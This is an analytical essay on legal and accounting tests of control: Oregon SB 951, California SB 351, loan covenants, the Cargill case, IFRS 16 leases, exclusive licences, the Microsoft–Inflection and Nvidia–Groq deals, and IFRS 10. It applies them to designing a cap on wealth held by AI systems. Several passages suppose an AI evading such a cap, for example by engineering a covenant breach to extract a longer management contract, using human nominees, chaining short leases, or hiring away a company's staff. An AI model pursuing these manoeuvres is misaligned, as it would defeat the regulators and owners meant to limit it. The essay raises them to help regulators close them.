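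Oregon's Senate Bill 951, which Governor Tina Kotek signed on 9 June 2025, states that businesses have tried to get around the ownership ban through "complex ownership structures, contracting practices, and other means". Health Law Advisor's *Oregon SB 951 Regulating the Corporate Practice of Medicine Is Signed into Law* (2025) called it the strictest law of its kind in the country and said it banned arrangements inherent to the friendly-PC model.

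The legislature passed a second bill in the same session to amend the first. Under the amended wording in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 3410* (2025), an MSO and the people who work for it may not:

- own or control a majority of the shares in a practice that the MSO manages
- vote the practice's shares by proxy or on someone else's behalf
- control the sale or transfer of the practice's shares or assets, except in listed circumstances
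- issue the practice's shares, pay its dividends, or buy or finance the purchase of a majority stake
- exercise de facto control over its administrative, business or clinical operations in a way that affects clinical decisions or the quality of care.

The ban on majority ownership includes an attribution rule. It adds together the shares held by the MSO and by its shareholders, directors, managers, employees and contractors, so an MSO generally can't avoid the ban by splitting a majority among several doctors on its payroll. A cap on AI-held wealth would need a similar rule for humans who hold shares on an AI's behalf.

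The bill also explains what de facto control means, whereas Ohio's House Bill 469 doesn't explain "controlling". The term includes having the final say over the hiring, pay and schedules of medical staff, staffing levels, the time allowed for each patient, diagnostic codes, clinical standards, billing policies, prices and contracts with insurers. It also covers advertising the practice under the name of a company that isn't a medical practice. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could find de facto control on other grounds.

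Most of these are business decisions, and a drafter could reuse them for Harbor with few changes. But Oregon's definition counts control only if it affects medical care, because the state's aim is to protect patients. That limit wouldn't suit a wealth cap, which is meant to cover an AI that makes all of Harbor's business decisions even if none of them affects anyone's health.

An MSO may still give a practice "support, advice and consultation" on all its business operations. It may also buy or lease the practice's assets at arm's length, so the doctor could own the practice while the MSO owns the building and equipment. Hospitals, long-term care facilities and many behavioural health providers are exempt from the restrictions.

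The exceptions for share transfers allow an MSO to have an agreement that takes effect if the doctor dies, loses a licence, is indicted for a felony or breaches the management contract. National Law Review observes that a transfer can't depend purely on the MSO's discretion, but that the exception for breach may reassure investors somewhat. It could reassure them much more if the contract imposes so many duties that a practice can hardly avoid breaching one.

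A contract term that violates these bans is void, and a doctor or practice that loses money can sue for damages, including punitive damages. That remedy works only if someone has a reason to complain. Harbor's owner receives 40% of the profit while the AI does the work, and might be happy with the arrangement. A cap that relied on the human owner to enforce it would probably fail whenever the AI ran the business well.

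The main prohibitions in Oregon's law do not yet apply to most existing arrangements. They took effect on 1 January 2026 for structures created after 9 June 2025, but older structures have until 1 January 2029 to comply (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Oregon Enacts Expansive Corporate Practice of Medicine Bill*, 2025).

### California's narrower law

California's Senate Bill 351, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 6 October 2025, covers any private equity group or hedge fund that has any kind of connection to a medical or dental practice in the state, as Cooley's *California’s New Laws Targeting Nonclinical Influence on Healthcare* (2025) notes. The law does not cover a management services organization (MSO) that has no such investor.

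The investors may not interfere with professional judgment on matters such as tests, referrals, treatment and the number of patients a doctor sees. According to CalMatters' *SB 351* (2025), they also may not control the content of medical records, the hiring and firing of clinical staff based on competence, the terms of contracts with insurers, the competence standards for contracts with other doctors, coding and billing, or the choice of equipment and supplies. Contract terms that give them these powers are void. The attorney general can seek a court order and recover legal costs.

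Health Law Advisor's *California Governor Signs SB 351 Strengthening the State’s Corporate Practice of Medicine Doctrine* (2025) points out that these requirements largely reflect existing case law and guidance from the state's medical board. The list doesn't include choosing the next owner of the doctor's shares, so an investor could comply and still have that right, which is the strongest one in a friendly PC.

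Outsiders may also assist or advise on the six matters, provided the doctor keeps ultimate responsibility for the decisions or approves them, according to Hooper Lundy's *California Codifies Limitations on Private Equity Involvement in Health Care*. This is reasonable in medicine, where a doctor who approves bad advice can lose a licence, but it would seriously weaken a cap on AI-held wealth. Harbor's owner could keep the right to approve every price and hire, then approve whatever the AI proposed. An examiner would have to ask whether the owner ever rejects a proposal, and whether the owner knows enough about the business to do so.

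California's definition of a hedge fund also excludes companies that only provide or manage debt secured on a health care facility's assets. Most laws about control are similarly lenient toward lenders, with good reason, but a loan can give the lender a lot of power over a business.

### Covenants, consents and step-in rights

*Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) divides covenants, the promises a borrower makes in a loan agreement, into three kinds. Affirmative covenants require the borrower to do things such as pay its taxes and send the lender its accounts. Negative covenants prohibit things such as selling assets or paying large dividends, though the lender can agree to an exception. Financial covenants limit figures in the accounts, for example by requiring debt to stay below four times annual cash flow.

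Financial covenants in bank loans are usually tested every quarter, while those in bonds are usually tested only when the borrower does something specific, such as taking on new debt. A borrower can therefore break a bank loan covenant just by having a few bad months. The lender may then demand the whole loan back at once, even if the borrower has never missed a payment, but lenders rarely do this and instead use the threat to renegotiate.

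In 2005, Digital Generation Systems reported that it had more debt than its loan agreement allowed. Its lenders waived the breach but cut its credit line from $15m to $4.5m. They also raised the interest rate by one percentage point, halved the amount it could spend on equipment and other long-term assets, and tightened the limits on dividends. The company had never been close to bankruptcy, and it had strong cash flow the following year, but its lenders had made several decisions that a board would normally make.

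Step-in rights go further by letting a lender, or someone it appoints, take over the borrower's part in a project or contract if the borrower fails to perform. They are in effect management contracts that begin only after such a failure. Lenders to power stations and toll roads often ask for them, because an unfinished project is poor security for a loan.

### When a lender answers for the borrower's debts

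A Minnesota case shows how much control a lender can take before a court treats the borrower's business as the lender's own. Warren Grain & Seed ran a grain elevator, buying grain from local farmers, storing it and reselling it. Cargill, a large grain dealer, began lending to Warren in 1964 with a limit of $175,000. Warren deposited its sales income with Cargill, which also had the first right to buy the grain Warren sold on the market.

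Beiers (1982), in *Principal and Agent*, describes how a new contract in 1967 gave Cargill access to Warren's books. Warren also needed Cargill's consent to spend more than $5,000 on improvements, guarantee another party's debt, declare a dividend, or buy or sell stock. Cargill raised the credit limit in stages to $1.25m and decided that Warren needed "very strong paternal guidance". An audit in April 1977 found that Warren was $4m in debt, and Warren closed owing Cargill $3.6m.

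Warren had also defaulted on its contracts with 86 farmers, who sued Warren and Cargill. The farmers won at trial, and Cargill appealed. In *A. Gay Jenson Farms Co. v. Cargill, Incorporated* (1981), the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld the verdict and held Cargill liable for Warren's contracts.

The court reasoned that Warren had become Cargill's agent. An agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control, with the consent of both. They don't need to call the relationship an agency or intend its legal consequences. The court found that Cargill had consented by telling Warren to carry out its recommendations, and that Warren bought grain on Cargill's behalf. To decide whether Cargill had enough control, the court relied on the Restatement (Second) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which says that a creditor who takes control of a debtor's business for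 their mutual benefit may become a principal.

The court listed nine signs of control, including Cargill's constant recommendations by telephone, its criticism of Warren's finances and salaries, its right to inspect the premises, its vetoes, and its financing of all Warren's grain purchases and expenses. In the court's view, Cargill had become "the owner of the operation without the accompanying legal indicia".

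Beiers was not persuaded by the list, because four of the nine signs were communications, two were arguably vetoes, and the other three were things that ordinary lenders do. Under the Restatement, a veto over large purchases or sales doesn't make a creditor a principal. The creditor has to take over management and direct which contracts the debtor may make. The court answered that the nine signs had to be viewed together, and that Cargill was an active participant in the business. Cargill also wanted more than interest, since one of its managers said it kept financing the business because it wanted the grain.

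Courts had let earlier lenders do much more. In *Buck v. Nash-Finch* (1960), a grocery wholesaler's finance subsidiary made a shopkeeper hire a manager who handled all the shop's money. The wholesaler wasn't liable, because the shopkeeper decided what stock to buy. In *Waldie v. Steers Sand & Gravel* (1945), a company that had guaranteed a contract and advanced money for it put an engineer in complete charge of the work. The engineer never gave directions, and the court refused to hold the company liable.

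*Waldie* conflicts with the accounting approach, under which a party can have power without using it. In one of the ASC 810 examples that Deloitte reproduces, a firm takes charge of mortgage loans only when borrowers stop paying, but it counts as having power from the start because it will make the most important decisions if they arise. A court deciding who should pay a debt can reasonably ask what the lender actually did. But a cap meant to prevent an AI from gaining too much power should lean towards the accounting approach, because once an AI has used its rights, it may be too late to do much.

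Harbor's AI fits the Restatement's description better than Cargill did, since it manages the company directly, decides which contracts Harbor makes and takes most of the profit. The AI could be liable for those contracts. But *Cargill* made the lender responsible for the borrower's debts and did not hold that the borrower's assets belonged to the lender. A cap would need a separate rule to count Harbor's assets as the AI's.

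### What changes after a broken covenant

*Cargill* is one unusual case. Nini and colleagues looked for the same kind of influence across American business. They used software to search the financial filings of 8,945 non-financial US companies from 1997 to 2008 for the word "covenant" near terms that suggested a breach or a waiver. They found 4,412 new breaches, counting only those by companies that had reported none in the previous four quarters. According to the version that Nini, Smith and Sufi published in 2012, between 10% and 20% of companies were in breach in any given year.

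Most of these companies were not close to failure. The median one had positive cash flow and a market value above the book value of its assets. Even so, a lot changed after the breach.

| Measure | Before the breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives forced out, per quarter | About 1.5% | 3% in the quarter of the breach, nearly 4% in the next |
| Total assets | Grew 10% over the year | Shrank 6% over the following year |
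| Cash | Fell by 3% of assets over the year | Rose by almost 2% of assets |
| Operating cash flow | Fell for five quarters | Rose by 5% of assets a year over three quarters |

The companies also cut payments to shareholders and hired more turnaround specialists, and their new loan agreements were more likely to require collateral and limit investment.

A breach seems to lead to more dismissals of chief executives than poor performance alone would. Nini and colleagues compared the companies in breach with others whose finances looked similar, and still found an effect of nearly 4% on forced departures over the following year. The timing also supports this, because performance had been getting worse for at least a year before the breach, but the dismissal rate stayed flat until the quarter in which it happened. The evidence on chief executives comes from a smaller group, the companies in the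 S&P 1500 share index, so it may not apply to a private company like Harbor.

Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano (2017) report that the number of independent directors rises by about 24% after a company breaches its loan terms, and that most of the new directors have links to creditors. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* used US census data on individual workplaces and found more closures after a breach at companies' less productive sites and in their non-core businesses.

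Little of this influence appears in the loan agreement. *Debt Contracting on Management* examines loan clauses that restrict a change of chief executive and notes that lenders use them relatively rarely. Such a clause could make the lender an insider under bankruptcy law and expose it to lawsuits. Lenders can instead signal that they would be more likely to grant a waiver if a specialist they trusted were in charge. Nini and colleagues cite the doughnut company Krispy Kreme, which replaced its chief executive with a turnaround specialist as part of its concessions after a breach. A rule that penalizes written control encourages lenders to exercise control informally, so an examiner needs the correspondence about a waiver as well as the waiver itself.

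### Most lenders are only protecting their money

Not every lender with covenants controls its borrowers. The bank that lent Harbor $42m presumably has covenants too, and nobody would call the bank Harbor's owner. A large bank has similar terms with thousands of companies. If a broken covenant were enough to count as control, an AI with a few modest loans could go over its cap without doing anything, just because one of its borrowers had a bad quarter.

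Lenders' influence also has limits. Even in the worst quarter in the study, about 96% of chief executives kept their jobs. Shares in companies that had broken a covenant later returned about 5% a year more than comparable investments, so the lenders' demands seem to have helped shareholders on average. A borrower can also escape by repaying the loan or finding another lender, while Harbor's human owner can't as easily leave a ten-year management contract.

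The gain to shareholders doesn't settle who was in control, since a manager who controls a company can also run it well. But the other points are strong, and they favour treating ordinary covenants as protective rights. A lender should count as a controller once it goes beyond vetoing the borrower's decisions and begins making them, for example by deciding which contracts the borrower makes or who runs it.

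Harbor's AI is both its manager and a lender, which makes the terms of its loan more dangerous than if someone else held it. Suppose the AI's $7m note required Harbor to keep at least $500,000 of equity. Harbor has $1m of equity and $50m of assets, so a fall of just over 1% in the value of its assets would break the covenant. An ordinary lender would have to wait for a breach, but the AI runs the company and could cause one by selling a building cheaply or writing down some stock. It could then offer to waive the breach in return for a longer management contract, and the owner would have to rely on figures the AI had prepared when deciding whether to accept.

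## Using an asset without owning it: exclusive licences and long leases

Options, management contracts and loan covenants give someone influence over a company. But an AI may only want to use one thing the company owns, such as a patent or a building full of computers. It can license the patent or lease the building while the shareholders keep control of the company.

Consolidation rules miss this because they apply to control of a company, which IFRS 10 determines with a three-part test. Suppose a data-centre company owns ten clusters of computers and leases one to an AI for four years. The company's directors still decide what to build, borrow and sell, so the AI would not consolidate the company, even though nobody else can use that cluster until the lease ends. The answer would be less clear if the company owned only that cluster, because its directors would have few other decisions to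 make. Accountants have separate rules for who controls a single asset.

### Who controls an asset

The IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework*, which sets out the general principles behind the international standards, defines an asset as an economic resource that someone controls, and an economic resource as a right that could produce economic benefits. In 2014, staff at the IASB, the board that writes the standards, recommended defining control as the present ability to decide how a resource is used and receive the resulting benefits. They also suggested treating exposure to the significant risks and rewards of ownership as a sign of control. For example, someone who would lose a lot of money if a cluster became obsolete probably has some say in how it is used.

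The asset is the right rather than the object, so a tenant and an owner can each have an asset in the same cluster. The tenant has the right to use it now, and the owner has the right to get it back. The Australian version of the framework, AASB's *The elements of financial statements*, says that rights can come from owning or leasing an object, holding a patent, or having know-how that isn't public. A right counts as an asset only if its holder can gain more from it than everyone else can. An AI can therefore benefit from a model that anyone may download and run for free, but the model isn't its asset.

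### When a contract is a lease

The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases* (IFRS 16) applies these principles to physical assets. A contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period of time in exchange for payment. To have that control, the customer must obtain substantially all the economic benefits from using the asset and have the right to direct its use. The US standard, ASC 842, defines a lease in almost the same way.

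A lease requires an identified asset. The contract can name the asset, or the supplier can identify it by handing it over. But if the supplier can swap the asset for another throughout the contract and would gain by doing so, the customer has no lease. In 2023, the committee that interprets the standards considered a ten-year contract for 100 electric bus batteries. It decided that each battery was an identified asset because, although the supplier could replace a battery at any time, it wouldn't expect to profit from doing so until the battery was at least three years old.

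Part of an asset can be leased if it is physically distinct, like one floor of a building. A share of a fibre-optic cable's capacity doesn't qualify unless it is substantially all of the capacity. By the same reasoning, an AI could lease a rack of servers, but a contract for 30% of a cluster's processing time would be a service rather than a lease.

A customer with exclusive use of an asset has all the economic benefits of using it, even if the asset sits idle part of the time. In an example from the IFRS Foundation, a customer leases ten rail cars for five years and has all the benefits because nobody else may use them. Paying the owner a share of the income doesn't change this, since the customer receives the income first and then pays rent out of it.

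A purely financial stake in an asset gives no right to use it. In a 2021 case, an electricity retailer guaranteed a wind farm a fixed price for its power and took the gain or loss when the market price differed. It also received the farm's renewable energy credits. The committee found no lease, because the retailer had no right to any of the electricity. An AI with a similar contract on a cluster's earnings would bear much of the risk of owning the cluster but could not run anything on it.

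The decisions that matter most in directing an asset's use are usually what it produces, when, where and how much. Operating and maintaining it normally don't count. In a 2020 case, a supplier ran and maintained a ship, and the contract fixed many of the decisions about its use in advance. The customer still directed the ship's use because it made the remaining decisions that affected the economic benefits. Likewise, an AI that chose which programs to run on a cluster would direct its use, even if the owner employed all the technicians. If the owner chose the programs and the AI only kept the machines working, the AI wouldn't have a lease.

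Restrictions that protect the owner, such as a ban on certain uses, don't usually stop a contract from counting as a lease, because they only define what the customer is renting.

Under IFRS 16, if an asset's use is fixed before the contract starts, a customer who designed the asset in a way that determines its use can have the right to direct it without making any later decisions. This could matter for an AI that designs a data centre or a factory, because it might make all its most important decisions before the building opens.

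### A leased cluster and an hourly cloud contract

Suppose the AI in the Harbor case, which has $8m in recorded assets and a $10m cap, wants to use a cluster of 500 AI chips. The cluster costs $20m and has a useful life of five years. The AI leases it for four years and pays $5.5m at the end of each year from what it earns selling services. The owner maintains the machines and may replace them only when they fail, while the AI decides what runs on them.

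The AI has a lease under both standards. Its accounts record the payments at their present value, because money due later is worth less than money due today. At an interest rate of 8%, the calculation is:

$5.5m/1.08 + $5.5m/1.08² + $5.5m/1.08³ + $5.5m/1.08⁴ = $18.2m

The AI therefore records a right-of-use asset of $18.2m and a debt of the same amount. It has acquired the use of the cluster for 80% of the cluster's life, but its net wealth on the first day has not changed. Under IFRS 16, the asset then shrinks faster than the debt. After two years the asset is $9.1m and the debt is $9.8m, so the lease reduces the AI's recorded net wealth by $700,000.

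The AI could instead rent the same number of chips from a cloud provider. At $2.50 per chip per hour, running 500 chips all year would cost $10.95m, about twice the rent on the lease (though the cloud price would normally include electricity). Because the provider can run the AI's programs on whichever machines are free, the contract has no identified asset and so is not a lease. The AI can do the same computing but records only an expense, not an asset.

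The different treatment makes some sense. A cloud provider selling by the hour can raise its prices or give the chips to another customer, while the owner of the leased cluster has to let the AI use it for four years. A government that wanted to cut off a dangerous AI might also find an hourly contract easier to stop. But a cap on wealth won't limit how much computing an AI can do, because an AI with a good income can buy computing time by the hour indefinitely.

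Small changes to a lease can also make the recorded asset disappear:

| Arrangement | Is it a lease under IFRS 16? | Asset the AI records at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the cluster | No, the AI owns it | $20m |
| Four-year lease at a fixed rent | Yes | $18.2m |
| Four-year lease with rent set only as a share of the AI's revenue | Yes | About zero |
| A 12-month lease with no option to extend or buy | Yes | Zero, if the AI uses the exemption for short leases |
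| 80% of the cluster's processing time for four years | Probably not | Zero |
| Cloud capacity by the hour | No | Zero |

A lease with rent set as a share of revenue has almost no recorded value because IFRS 16 leaves such payments out of the debt until they fall due. This is reasonable for a shop that can't predict its sales, but a drafter shouldn't use the recorded value to measure control. The 80% share probably isn't a lease because it isn't physically distinct and, on most readings, isn't substantially all of the capacity. IFRS 16 gives no percentage for "substantially all".

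The standard has some protection against artificial arrangements. It counts an optional extension as part of the lease if the customer is reasonably certain to use it, given the financial incentives. It also treats contracts as one if the same parties sign them as a package at about the same time. Neither rule clearly covers an AI that signs a new 12-month lease each year with no promise of another.

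To judge whether a tenant controls something valuable, the length of the lease has to be compared with the life of the asset. Nobody thinks an office tenant is rich because of a long lease, and the tenant can't sell the building or keep it when the lease ends. But four years, a tiny part of the life of a piece of land, is most of the useful life of a computer chip. Under ASC 842, this comparison helps determine whether a lease is close to a purchase, and 75% of the asset's remaining life is a reasonable threshold. At 80%, the cluster's owner would account for the lease much like a sale.

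### What an exclusive licence transfers

IFRS 16 excludes patent and copyright licences, and ASC 842 excludes all intangible assets. IAS 38, the international standard for intangible assets, has its own test of control, which requires the power to obtain the resource's future benefits and to restrict other people's access to them, according to SAIT's *Accounting for Tax Practitioners* (2025). An exclusive patent licence gives the licensee the ability to keep others out, and even the patent's owner may not use the invention commercially. A non-exclusive licensee can use the invention, but so can the owner and anyone else the owner chooses.

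An exclusive licence may still cover only a small part of a patent. The field is the set of uses it covers, the territory is where it applies, and the term is how long it lasts. Suppose Harbor has a patent on a battery material with eight years left. The patent earns $4m a year from cars and $1m from phones. An exclusive licence for cars, worldwide and for all eight years, covers 80% of the earnings. If half the car income comes from Europe and the licence excludes Europe, the share falls to 40%. If the licence also lasts only four years, it falls to 20%:

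0.8 (field) × 0.5 (territory) × 0.5 (term) = 0.2

This calculation ignores growth and interest, but it is a quick way to check how much exclusivity a particular contract gives. It should use the patent's earnings before royalties, because a high royalty makes the licence less profitable without giving the owner any more say over how the licensee uses the invention.

The length of the term matters even more for a patent than for a cluster, because the cluster's owner gets back a machine with a year of useful life, while a patent is worthless once it expires. An owner who grants an exclusive licence for the patent's whole life, in every field and territory, keeps only the title and the royalties.

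The rights the owner keeps also need checking. A right to inspect the licensee's sales records, or to end the licence if the licensee stops paying, protects only the owner's income. If the owner can still use the invention in the licensed field, or license it to a competitor, the licence isn't really exclusive. If the owner can end the licence at any time without giving a reason, the licensee is in the same weak position as a manager on 30 days' notice.

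### Drug licences that count as acquisitions

US merger law already treats some licences as purchases. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties to a large acquisition must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait before completing it. The FTC's staff has long applied these requirements to exclusive patent licences because it considers them in substance the same as buying the patent.

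For years the staff asked whether the licence transferred all the rights to "make, use, and sell" the product. Drug companies then began to grant licences under which the owner kept the right to manufacture, but only to supply the licensee. These licences had the same commercial effect as the earlier ones but didn't meet the test. A test that requires every right on a list to change hands is easy to avoid, because the owner can keep one that doesn't matter.

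The FTC replaced the test with a rule published in the Federal Register (2013). A drug licence is now an acquisition if it transfers "all commercially significant rights", meaning rights that let only the recipient use the patent in a particular therapeutic area or for a particular condition. It is still an acquisition if the owner keeps the right to manufacture the drug for the licensee, or to help develop and promote it.

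In the FTC's examples of how the rule applies, a licence for all veterinary uses is an acquisition even if the owner keeps every human use. An exclusive distribution agreement isn't an acquisition, because the distributor sells the product without receiving any exclusive patent rights. A co-exclusive licence isn't one either, because it leaves someone else free to use the patent in the same field.

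The rule applies only to drug deals above a certain value, which was $70.9m in 2013. The FTC had received 66 filings for exclusive patent licences in the previous five years, all for drug patents, and it expected the new test to cover about 30 more deals a year. Exclusive licences in other industries can still require notification under the general law.

PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, argued that the FTC should consider the extent of the rights the owner kept. The FTC replied that if only the licensee can use the patent commercially, the owner has transferred the rights, regardless of how much the owner helps or how the two share the profit. PhRMA also objected that the rule singled out one industry, and sued.

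PhRMA lost in the trial court in 2014 and on appeal in 2015. In *Pharmaceutical Research v. FTC*, Judge Edwards wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the FTC could deal with a problem in the only industry where it had found one. The ruling is weak support for the idea that the licences were acquisitions, because PhRMA did not dispute it, although the industry's decision not to contest the point is some evidence in its favour. The court also relied on *Chevron*, a precedent that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 but said that earlier decisions based on it would stand.

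The drafter of a cap could use the FTC's definition with "field of use" in place of "therapeutic area". The definition would need a minimum term, which it now lacks, because a three-month licence shouldn't put an AI over its cap. It would also need to cover co-exclusive licences in which the other licensee doesn't intend to use the patent. Otherwise an AI could avoid the cap by having a friendly company hold a duplicate licence.

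### Microsoft's deal with Inflection

Even a non-exclusive licence can accompany the transfer of most of a business. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired several employees of Inflection, an AI company with a chatbot called Pi. They turned out to be almost the whole team, including two of the three founders. Microsoft also bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring, and increased Inflection's credit line. Britain's competition authority blacked out the sums in its published decision, but press reports put the licensing payment at $650m, according to growthyweb's *Microsoft Avoids In-Depth UK Investigation Over Hiring from AI Firm Inflection* (2024).

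Inflection remained an independent company with its own shareholders and a new chief executive, and it kept title to Pi and all its intellectual property. Neither a title search nor a test for exclusive rights alone would have shown a change.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) nevertheless found that Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which UK law defines as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. Buying "bare assets", such as equipment, isn't enough. The CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by buying the same things separately on the open market, and whether it gained more because those things had already worked together. It also looked for economic continuity, meaning that part of Inflection's old business was continuing inside Microsoft.

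Microsoft objected that each employee had chosen individually to resign and accept a job, and that no minimum number had to join for the deal to go ahead. It said the licence only protected the new staff from being sued for using what they knew. Inflection could still develop its products and license them to others, while the former Inflection staff worked on Microsoft's assistant, Copilot.

The CMA answered that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without the people who develop it. It considered the team and its know-how enough on their own to be an enterprise, and the licence reinforced this view. Microsoft had also obtained access to Inflection's computing clusters, but the CMA did not need that to reach its conclusion. It found that Microsoft had, in substance, acquired Inflection's ability to develop chatbots and the AI models behind them.

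The deal counted as a merger, but the CMA cleared it on 4 September 2024 after a first-stage investigation. Pi had a very small share of UK chatbot use, and competitors could easily copy its features.

Under IAS 38, a company usually can't record its staff as an asset, because they can leave. An examiner who relied on the accounts for this deal would therefore see a licence and miss the team that the CMA considered most important. The CMA's test is better at catching this, but the CMA applies it to a single transaction, with months of evidence and access to internal documents. An official checking whether thousands of AIs are under a cap couldn't do that for each one.

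### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Nvidia made a similar arrangement in December 2025 with Groq, a company that designs AI chips. It took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and another executive, Sunny Madra. Groq still operates independently, and Nvidia says the arrangement supports innovation, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*.

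Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, puts the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq at $17bn, while the Russian outlet ServerNews, in *Минюст США проверит сделку NVIDIA с Groq, но это ничего не изменит* (2026), puts it at $20bn. Both figures are far above the size at which US law requires companies to report an acquisition. But by the FTC's reasoning about drug patents, a non-exclusive licence isn't an acquisition because it transfers no exclusive rights. Companies also don't have to notify the government before offering people jobs.

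The New York Times reported on 9 September 2026 that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured its licensing deal with Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny (Reuters, *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*, 2026). The licence included hiring Ross (Stanciuc, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, 2026). The investigation was still open in mid-September. US notification rules let the authorities disregard a device used for the purpose of avoiding the rules, but the authorities have to prove that purpose.

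An AI could do something similar to a company like Harbor on a much smaller scale. It could take a non-exclusive licence to Harbor's software, offer better-paid work to the six engineers who maintain it, and serve Harbor's customers from the cluster it leases. Harbor would keep its patents and shareholders, and the AI would gain no title or exclusive rights. An examiner who looked at each contract separately would probably find nothing wrong, so it is better to ask where Harbor's customers, staff and products have gone.

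## Testing for control under IFRS 10

An examiner who has collected all of Harbor's contracts must still decide whether together they give the AI control. Accountants decide this using IFRS 10, the 2011 international standard on consolidation. AASB (2011), the Australian version, has the same text and the same 16 numbered examples. In the standard, "investor" means the party being tested for control, which can be anyone involved with the company, including lenders and hired managers. Harbor's AI therefore counts as an investor even though it has no shares.

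A party controls a company if, and only if, it has all of the following:

- power over the company, meaning existing rights that give it the current ability to direct the relevant activities
- exposure, or rights, to variable returns, which are gains or losses that change with the company's performance
- the ability to use its power to affect those returns.

The result for Harbor depends on some further details. Assume the AI's contract lets it set budgets and prices, hire staff and arrange loans without the owner's approval. The owner can end the contract early only for a serious breach, and if Harbor fails, the bank gets its money back before the AI does.

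### What Harbor is for and which decisions matter

An accountant begins with the company's purpose and design. In most companies, shareholders elect the directors who run the business, so whoever has most of the votes controls the company unless there is some other arrangement that changes this. But founders can set up a company so that votes decide only administrative matters and everything else is governed by contracts. The accountant must then work out from the contracts who makes the decisions and which risks the founders meant each party to bear. Helping to design a company isn't enough to control it, though it gives a party the chance to give itself a powerful role.

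Harbor is a trading business whose shares carry ordinary votes, but a contract lets an outsider make its business decisions for ten years. It also has only $1m of equity against $50m of assets, so its lenders bear more risk than usual. An accountant can't tell who controls a company like this from the share register alone, and has to read the contract and the note as well.

The next step is to identify the relevant activities, meaning those that significantly affect what the company earns or loses. They can include buying and selling goods, choosing and disposing of assets, developing products and raising money. Decisions about these activities include setting budgets and appointing, paying or dismissing managers. Harbor's AI makes almost all of these decisions. The owner can still vote to issue shares or wind the company up, but those decisions are rare.

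Sometimes two parties direct different activities of the same company. In the standard's first example, one investor develops a medical product and gets it approved, and another then makes and sells it. Power belongs to whichever investor directs the activity that most affects the company's returns. The IASB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011) records that the board considered finding that nobody controls such a company, but decided against this because a party could then avoid consolidation just by handing some of the decisions to somebody else. The drafter of a cap should keep this rule, because otherwise Harbor's AI could escape the cap by leaving the choice of suppliers to the owner.

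### Rights that give power

Power depends on what a party can do, whether or not it has done it. For example, a shareholder with 40% of the votes and a contractual right to appoint, remove and pay the managers has power even if it has never used that right and probably never will. A record of directing the company is evidence of power but isn't conclusive. An AI with no contract and no votes that makes every decision because the owner finds it convenient may have no power under IFRS 10.

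Only substantive rights count, meaning rights that the holder can use in practice. A right can fail this test if using it brings a heavy financial penalty, if the exercise price is high, if the holder lacks the information needed to use it, or if no one else is willing and able to do a manager's job. In the Harbor case, even if the owner could dismiss the AI at will, that right might not count if no other manager understood the systems the AI had built.

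Protective rights never give power, and they don't prevent anyone else from having it. They concern fundamental changes to the business or apply in exceptional circumstances. The standard's examples include a lender's right to seize assets after a missed payment and a minority shareholder's right to approve unusually large spending. Harbor's bank has protective rights. So does Harbor's owner, because in the standard's examples a right to dismiss a manager only for breach of contract is protective.

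But a right that depends on a future event isn't always protective. As in the American example about mortgage loans, a party that takes charge only when customers stop paying can have power from the start.

When votes do direct the company, the accountant compares the party's votes with everybody else's:

| The party's votes | The other shareholders | Does the party have power? |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | Thousands, none with more than 1% | Yes |
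| 45% | Two with 26% each and three with 1% each | No |
| 45% | Eleven with 5% each | Unclear without more evidence |
| 40%, and the right to appoint, remove and pay managers | Twelve with 5% each | Yes |
| 35% | Three with 5% each and many smaller ones; 75% of all votes take part in recent meetings | No |

The other shareholders could outvote the 48% holder only by casting more than 92% of their own votes against it. Two shareholders acting together can outvote the first 45% holder, but it takes ten to outvote the second. The 35% holder has about 47% of the votes cast at a typical meeting, just short of a majority. An AI with 48% of a large listed company could therefore control it under IFRS 10, but a rule that defined control as holding more than half the votes would not cover that AI.

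### Votes the AI could acquire

Options and convertible debt count towards control if the right to acquire the votes is substantive. In one example, a shareholder with 30% of the votes has a two-year option to buy half of the other shareholder's 70%, which would give it 65%. The exercise price is far above what the shares are worth, and this is unlikely to change, so the option doesn't count and the 70% holder has power.

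In another example, three shareholders each have a third of the votes. One of them also holds debt that it can convert into shares at any time, which would raise its share of the votes to 60%. This shareholder has power over the company, because the conversion price is out of the money, but not deeply, and converting would benefit the shareholder's own, closely related business.

Harbor's note is closer to the second example. Converting would cost the AI $600,000 in book value, about 9% of the note. But it would also become entitled to 80% of the profit that now goes to the owner, so its total share would rise from 60% to 92%:

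0.6 + (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.92

Suppose the note pays 8% interest and Harbor makes $2m a year after paying it. The AI now gets $1.2m of the profit and $560,000 in interest, or $1.76m in total. After conversion, Harbor would no longer owe the interest, so its profit before tax would be $2.56m, and the AI's share would be $2.36m. The extra income would cover the loss in book value in about a year. The AI would lose its right to be repaid before the shareholders, which matters in a company with so much debt, but the price is hardly a barrier to conversion.

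The right also has to be available when decisions need to be made. In one set of examples, shareholders can change a company's policies only at a meeting, which they can't hold for at least 30 days. A party with an option that it can exercise in 25 days already has power if the option is deeply in the money, because it will have the votes before anyone else can act. A party with a contract to buy the shares in six months does not yet have power.

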